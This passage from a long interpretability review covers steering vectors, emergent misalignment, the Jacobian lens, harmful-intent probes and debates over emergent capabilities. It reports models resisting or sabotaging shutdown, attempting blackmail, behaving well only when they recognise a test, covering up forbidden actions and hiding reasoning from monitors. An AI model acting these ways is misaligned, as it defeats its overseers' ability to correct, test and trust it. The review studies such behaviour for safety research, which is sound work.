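Suppose the residual stream held two numbers at each token instead of thousands. On three honest answers, the numbers are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 0), which average (4, 1). On three dishonest answers, they are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 0), so honesty shows up in the first number. If a new prompt produces (1, 2), steering with a strength of 0.5 adds half the direction, giving (2.5, 2).

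The researcher then has to check whether the model behaves differently. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures steerability as the increase in the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted answers per unit of steering strength. If the difference goes from −1 at strength 0 to 2 at strength 2, the steerability is 1.5.

Hendrycks reports using representation engineering to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. Other researchers have found steering less dependable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model. Steering tends to work on average, but on some prompts it has almost no effect or the opposite of the intended one,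 and some behaviours barely respond. Strong steering can also make the model's writing worse. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour.

Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt. For the same behaviour, different kinds of prompt gave directions that pointed different ways but worked about equally well. Top-down methods therefore have the same problem as circuits, which is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

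Bhattarai and Alhanai found that they could often tell in advance which behaviours would respond. They compared the length of the direction with how much the activity varied within each group of answers:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of direction)² ÷ (variance with the trait + variance without it)

In the example above, the ratio is 9 ÷ 2.67, or about 3.4. If the answers in each group were twice as spread out, the direction would be the same but the ratio would drop to about 0.8. Across 38 datasets and six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial data with a known true direction. In that data, the ratio closely tracked how well the method had recovered the true direction, which suggests that steering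 fails partly because researchers have found the wrong direction.

These tests used multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply more widely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in activity and how well steering worked. It used the raw size of the difference, without allowing for the spread within each group, which might be why its result differs from Bhattarai and Alhanai's.

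A bigger limitation than unreliability, for explaining emergent capabilities, is that most of this work concerns traits, such as honesty or agreeableness, that small models can show as well as large ones. Finding a direction that makes a model more honest does little to explain how a larger model became able to do something new.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

A few directions seem to explain much of one unexpected behaviour, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. "Emergent" here means that narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, not that the behaviour appears with scale.

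In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

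OpenAI researchers followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared a model's sparse features before and after fine-tuning and found several that seemed to represent misaligned characters. The most influential represented a toxic persona, and they could make misbehaviour more or less common by strengthening or weakening it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B and used it to suppress misbehaviour in other versions, including ones they had fine-tuned on different data.

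Higher-level description succeeds here, because knowing that fine-tuning has strengthened a toxic persona is much more useful than having a list of the thousands of weights that changed. But the model could presumably represent such characters before fine-tuning, so these studies explain why it began to use those representations, not how it acquired a new ability.

### Reading a model's intermediate steps

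*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining an ability. It looks for the concepts that a model uses on the way to an answer, which are at a level between single components and broad traits.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to say the token, either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at a given layer would affect the final layer, then average the result over 1,000 prompts. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever the model happens to be doing on one prompt. It gives a single matrix, J, for each layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, they can then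 read the activity at any token as

token scores = output weights × J × activity

The highest-scoring tokens are a rough list of concepts the model could readily put into words. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears among these tokens in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

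The same direction can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To see how much they matter, the researchers split the model's representation of a middle step into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the lens part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

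That 6% is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because it suggests that once the few lens directions are fixed, most other detail about the middle step hardly affects the answer. It is stronger evidence for a higher-level description than the steering results provide. It also comes from large commercial models and concerns reasoning, which is an ability rather than a trait.

However, the description works only for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. They also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while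 scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. The researchers think that the lens captures flexible reasoning and misses more automatic processing, but they can't yet predict which of the two a new task will need.

The lens can also help explain behaviour that would be very hard to trace head by head. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and it learns a secret it could use for blackmail. As the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but after the researchers removed the directions for such words, it did so in 13. So the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

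There is less evidence about how this changes with scale. When the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, it tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. But they don't know whether small models have an equally rich set of these concepts, a smaller one, or none. To explain an emergent capability, researchers would need to compare a model that has it with a smaller one that doesn't.

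### What a direction leaves out

Researchers who favour circuits can accept all these results and still object that they don't explain how the model computes anything. Neel Nanda makes this point in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate steps in this way, and reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group.

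When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence that the model calculates in steps, in that order, but it doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 17. Researchers do know how the small modular addition network adds, down to the trigonometric identities it uses, because they studied its weights.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified what causes a concept to become active. Their lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. For example, it might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the spider has eight legs. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which shows intermediate steps more reliably but is still a way of reading variables.

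This gap matters for emergent capabilities. A small model might fail at two-step questions because it never represents the middle step, or because it represents the step but has no circuit that can use it. The lens could help distinguish these cases, but in the second, researchers would still need to identify the missing circuit.

Researchers might use the lens to decide where to look. Gurnee and colleagues ranked attention heads in the middle layers by how well they passed lens directions from one token to another, and picked the top 1%. They then planted a concept in the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It normally named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time with those heads ablated. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

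## The case for judging explanations by their use

With the Jacobian lens, researchers could tell that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test, but not how. Some people in the field consider that enough. They think that completely reverse-engineering a large model is neither necessary nor the best aim, and that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps with a task that has measurable results. If several circuits fit a behaviour equally well, they will use whichever one helps.

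The fullest statement of this view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025. They give three reasons for abandoning their team's earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering models. The field's progress, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, in which a large model reasons at length and uses tools over many steps. Finally, models had begun to do things that safety researchers had previously only speculated about, so researchers could now study them directly.

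Some of the obstacles the team lists are familiar from smaller models, such as backup components that make an ablation hard to interpret. To the team, networks seem to contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have had some success with the clear structure but have made little progress on the rest. If an emergent capability depended mostly on the tail, circuits might never explain it. But the team offers this only as an interpretation, and grants that complete reverse-engineering might still work with enough time and investment.

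### Sparse features against a simple probe

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks for finding sparse features. At first they judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could reproduce a model's activity with only a few features active. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the team's change of course, Nanda admits to learning little in the first half of 2024. A perfect reproduction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how a slightly smaller error would affect anything they wanted to do.

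So they gave the features a job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 on using them to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful, even if the user has added a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). The obvious competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors there is. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results:

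score = weight₁ × activity₁ + weight₂ × activity₂ + … + constant

Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples, and a high score means that the prompt is probably harmful. The sparse version works the same way but uses only a few sparse features. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses thousands of numbers may rely on accidents of the training examples, such as their formatting, whereas one limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

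They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and held back 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some of these prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming passage in capital letters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

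The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single sparse feature could properly separate even the training prompts. With around 20 features, the sparse probe handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

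Part of the reason is that the autoencoders lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reproduction of the activity instead of the original, the AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the autoencoders they had trained further. The probe went from misjudging about one pair in a thousand to misjudging one in 20 or 25. On familiar prompts the AUROC fell by less than 0.003, so someone who tested only those would have missed the larger drop.

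The comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse features, because they had helped to clean up the data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also spot such flaws, and that sparse probes didn't consistently beat simple alternatives. Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but said that these alone didn't justify a change of direction. They were also influenced by other groups' poor results when using sparse features to steer models or make them forget things.

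These results are about the parts from which researchers build circuits. They don't show that circuits are the wrong kind of explanation, and a linear probe doesn't explain how a model uses the information the probe detects. But attribution graphs depend on transcoders, which Google DeepMind found to have similar strengths and weaknesses to autoencoders, so a graph could omit something that a linear probe would find. Circuits made of neurons avoid that particular loss. But when Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what they respond to and what they add to the output, those neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

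### Proxy tasks

Nanda's team concluded that they should have been testing their methods on proxy tasks all along. A proxy task is a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a goal for future models. It is a good proxy if success at it would convince a researcher of progress toward the real goal.

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The long-term goal is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task was to stop this model from doing so. Anthropic's researchers steered it with a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and sparse features did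 no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which would confound the result, but they doubt that it did.

They described this as control more than understanding. A method can be useful without explaining anything. But a proxy task can also test an explanation, since a useful explanation should predict something. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

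A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, which the team supervised, bears more directly on how models gain new abilities. They compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. The base model may therefore have already been able to backtrack, but not to identify when it should. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. At those points, they steered the base model to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

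That explains a newly acquired ability without mentioning circuits, and the explanation was put to a test it could have failed. It still leaves a good deal for circuits to explain, including how the base model backtracks at all and what determines when the other model does. The ability also came from extra training, so the result may not apply to abilities that appear only at scale.

### Trying simple methods first

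The team's other rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and to try complicated ones only when those fail. They did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Judging from its chain of thought, the model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down came first. The researchers added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time, so they didn't need to study its internals.

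In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted despite the remedy. The rule also depends on models writing down what they are thinking, and there is now evidence that they do so less.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have actually misbehaved, for example by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. People need to find out why, which often means establishing what a model was "thinking" at the time.

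The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. According to Lindsey's update of 3 December, it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction.

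Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes some of the model's activity in writing, and the second tries to recover the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate recovery. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed occasions when the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post from 2026, objects that the first copy can invent thoughts. Because of this risk, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

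These changes of course do not settle whether circuits can explain a model's capabilities. Lindsey's reasons are about urgency, and a team could share them while expecting complete reverse-engineering to succeed in 20 years. Google DeepMind's decision is more informative because it rested partly on years of slow progress, but slow progress is mainly evidence that the work takes a lot of time and effort. Nanda goes further in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". That is an experienced researcher's forecast, and other experienced researchers disagree.

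### Abilities that nobody has seen yet

A method tuned to today's tasks may fail on abilities that no model has yet. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares such methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until it works. The fix may last, but nobody knows what would break it. If researchers understood why a method worked, they would have a better idea of which changes to a model would break it, and might get some warning. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point.

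The worry is especially serious for emergent capabilities, because a proxy task needs a model that already shows the behaviour. People had theorised for years about models recognising tests, but according to Nanda and colleagues, only minor cases were seen before 2025. When a problem has no good proxy yet, they usually advise waiting until models are more capable, so an explanation would come only after the capability had appeared. The circuit-based progress measures for modular addition also had this problem.

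Nanda and colleagues reply that if very advanced AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look much like current language models. They add that it is hard to predict which basic findings will carry over to new systems, and that much past interpretability work has not done so. They also tell researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but still miss every strategic lie.

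The first part of this reply doesn't help much with emergent capabilities, because a new ability can appear in a model that looks very like its predecessor, as Sonnet 4.5's skill at recognising tests did. The second part is stronger, because defenders of complete understanding would have to show that their own findings would last any longer. A reader of Gao's essay argues further that models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone could hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader asks why the ambitious side shouldn't call its work pragmatic if it will settle for good but incomplete answers.

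### Researchers who still want full understanding

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible reward justifies the attempt. He also points to recent progress. The IOI circuit had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team trained new models designed to have simpler circuits, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test of faithfulness, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of over sentences from the same task.

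These are small, specially built models, and randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. Gao takes this to mean that the field has a clear measure of progress and plenty of room to improve, and sees a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a plausible next goal. Nanda's team would want to know what anyone could do with such a model. Cammarata, whose work at Goodfire suggests that most neurons are interpretable, has also become more hopeful about understanding networks directly over the past few years.

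Basic findings can prove useful in unplanned ways. Chris Potts's essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites induction heads, whose discovery helped engineers design better versions of a rival to the transformer. A rule that every project must show a measurable benefit within weeks might have excluded that work. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of enquiry is making progress, but a researcher can decide to continue.

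Judging research by its measurable results can also mean missing problems that understanding the model would reveal. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and count a lower test score as success. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tried appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both camps, proposes handing the work of understanding a model to another AI system. Researchers would train this assistant to predict the model's behaviour from its internal activity. In a first version, one part of the assistant compresses the activity into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions from that list alone, so people can inspect what the answers rely on. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, which is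 an advantage with large models. But the assistant might come to understand an emergent capability far better than anyone who reads its list of concepts.

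## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or only seem to?

Emergent capabilities are a problem for the circuits view mainly because they seem to appear suddenly. Researchers may learn little about a large model's ability by studying small models that lack it entirely, but the problem is much less serious if the small models already have the ability and just perform it badly.

### How scoring can create a jump

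In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. A model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model gets larger, which means that the probability it gives to the correct next token rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

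accuracy ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look more sudden, since a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will probably score zero on a hundred questions. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. This isn't strictly true, and Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula only as an approximation.

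They checked the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts.

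Berti and colleagues think this argument is weaker than it looks. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of whether it can add. They also note that accuracy in the GPT-3 results still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model size and another, and that plotting it on a logarithmic scale makes the rise look gentler. Wei and colleagues had already found three BIG-Bench tasks on which performance jumped even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

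The argument explains how a jump can appear without any abrupt change in the model, but it doesn't show that every jump arises this way.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

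Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the two sets of exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which can rise by any amount, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. But scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, which makes this more a delayed start than a sudden jump. The threshold also suggests that size matters largely because it lowers the loss. If so, a smaller model could gain some of these abilities through longer training. However, loss doesn't always predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities on unfamiliar data.

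A 2025 study by Gu and others, which Berti and colleagues also describe, found sharper transitions. The researchers mixed fictional biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. When the biographies were too small a share of the data, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Learning began abruptly above a certain share, and also above a certain model size. Both transitions were visible in the loss itself, so the scoring method can't explain them.

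By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps in performance. This is good evidence that sudden improvement isn't typical of standard benchmarks across many models. It is weaker evidence about any single family, because families trained on different data may gain an ability at different sizes, and pooling them can blur any jumps.

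### Different results at the same size

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a curve that seems to show the effect of size may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size had the same data and settings, and differed only in random choices such as their starting weights. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

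At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and the rest mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, which was enough to produce jumps in individual curves. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. But someone who trains one model at each size might well see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%.

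The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the hardest token. There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Single-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. That is well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model per size could easily place the threshold too high.

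To test larger models with less compute, the researchers reset part of the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models, 80 times each with different random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least as well as random guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around chance or better. The two groups differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a modest ability. Because the experiment reset only part of each model, it is an imperfect substitute for training large models from scratch.

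### Why smooth improvement is still hard to predict

Even if an ability improves smoothly on average, the next model's performance may be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

On one set of science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, closely tracked the amount of computing used in training for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer was compared only with the other options on offer, as in a multiple-choice test, the share of questions showing this close link fell to 40%. Scoring the model's choice as right or wrong weakened the link with computing further.

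The problem is that the probability of the wrong options changes too. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06, so it picks the wrong answer even though the probability of the right one has doubled. The researchers found that switching to a smoother score did little to solve this, because any score that compares the options depends on how the wrong ones change.

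This qualifies the 2023 argument that smoother scoring can make improvement predictable as well as gradual. It also means that a circuit-based account of how a model supports the right answer won't predict what the model says unless it also covers whatever supports the alternatives. The logit difference that researchers used for the IOI circuit has the advantage of including both.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

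A model can also learn abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and larger networks have room for more.

The theory also assumes that a few skills are useful very often and most are useful rarely. Specifically, the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then after a network has learned n skills,

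remaining avoidable loss ∝ 1/n^α

If α is 1, for example, doubling the number of skills halves the avoidable loss. The hundredth skill helps with only about one prediction in 16,000. Learning it may greatly improve the model's performance on those predictions, but it barely changes the overall loss. Thousands of these small improvements add up to a smooth loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with 500 small tasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. Some tasks were much more common than others. Networks learned each task suddenly and learned the common ones at smaller sizes, while their average loss fell smoothly. The researchers designed the data to match the theory, so the result shows only that this pattern is possible.

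The pattern is messier in real language. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, since enough small skills could account for any gradual curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a rival account in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud and colleagues' theory also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

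Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from real text in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 training runs, including 60 models of different sizes, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on individual tokens tended to stay level, drop over a short interval and level off again. They used the points where these drops occurred to closely reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell as models grew. However, they fitted a curve with one main drop to every token, which partly builds in the pattern they were looking for. Predicting one token in one passage is also much less than what people usually mean by a capability.

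### Tasks that need several skills

The quantization model mostly treats skills as independent, but many tasks need several at once. Suppose a model has to translate a Spanish word into English, put it in capitals and write it backwards, and that it succeeds only if all three steps work. If the steps succeed independently, its chance of success is the product of the three. In these invented figures, the models get larger from top to bottom:

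| Model | Translate | Capitalise | Reverse | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 80% | 98% | 3% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 5% | 4% |
| D | 95% | 99% | 90% | 85% |

Between A and C, the model becomes much better at translation, but the score for the whole task hardly changes. Between C and D, it learns to reverse words, and the score rises sharply. The arithmetic is similar to that of the ten-token answer, but every part of that answer improved gradually, whereas here the model has gained the ability to do a step it couldn't do before. The two curves could look the same, so researchers would have to test the steps separately to tell which had happened.

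Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did roughly this for models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that combined them, and recorded when each model passed a fixed level of accuracy during training. Models from different families learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. A combined task usually appeared no earlier than any of its parts (54 of 76 comparisons), but it came before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three. A model can therefore sometimes do a combined task before it passes the researchers' test for one of the parts.

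The researchers also tried to predict a combined task's learning curve from those of other tasks that the model represented in a similar way. The predictions were fairly good, but for every model the average error grew when they used only simple tasks. Combined tasks seem to share something that simple ones lack, perhaps a way to pass the result of one step to the next. If so, a researcher could find a circuit for every step and still not explain the ability. The method can't predict an entirely new ability, because the researchers worked out how a model represents a task from prompts the model already answered correctly.

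### What a curve can reveal about circuits

Even if a jump comes only from strict scoring, small models may use a different mechanism from large ones, rather than a weaker or less reliable form of the same circuit. A model might replace memorised sums with a general method while its chance of getting each digit right rose steadily. The score can also stay flat while the mechanism changes, as it did in the modular-addition network.

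A jump might instead come from a single missing part. The smaller model should then already contain most of the circuit, and researchers could test the explanation by supplying the missing part. Venhoff and Arcuschin did something similar when they told a base model when to backtrack and recovered much of a reasoning model's advantage. The circuits view would be harder to defend if the parts that matter in the large model had no counterparts in the smaller one, or if those counterparts did something different.

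Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to compare two models with the same size and training data, only one of which has the ability, than to compare a small model with a large one. The matched models should have far fewer differences unrelated to the ability, so the circuit responsible should be easier to find.

Smooth curves wouldn't refute the top-down view either, because emergence in the complex-systems sense doesn't require an abrupt change. Researchers would have to examine the internals of both a larger and a smaller model to learn whether the larger one has a useful higher-level description or shares a circuit with the smaller one.

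## Do large models use the mechanisms found in small ones?

It is easiest to compare the internals of large and small models on tasks that models of nearly every size can manage.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four such tasks in copies of each Pythia model saved throughout training. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun to suit a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

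The heads in these circuits changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training text and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes "12" when given "11", lost that role late in training, just as another head took it over. The model's scores hardly changed during these shifts.

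To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers gave each step of the IOI circuit a score:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads identified for it ÷ effect of ablating every component that could contribute to it

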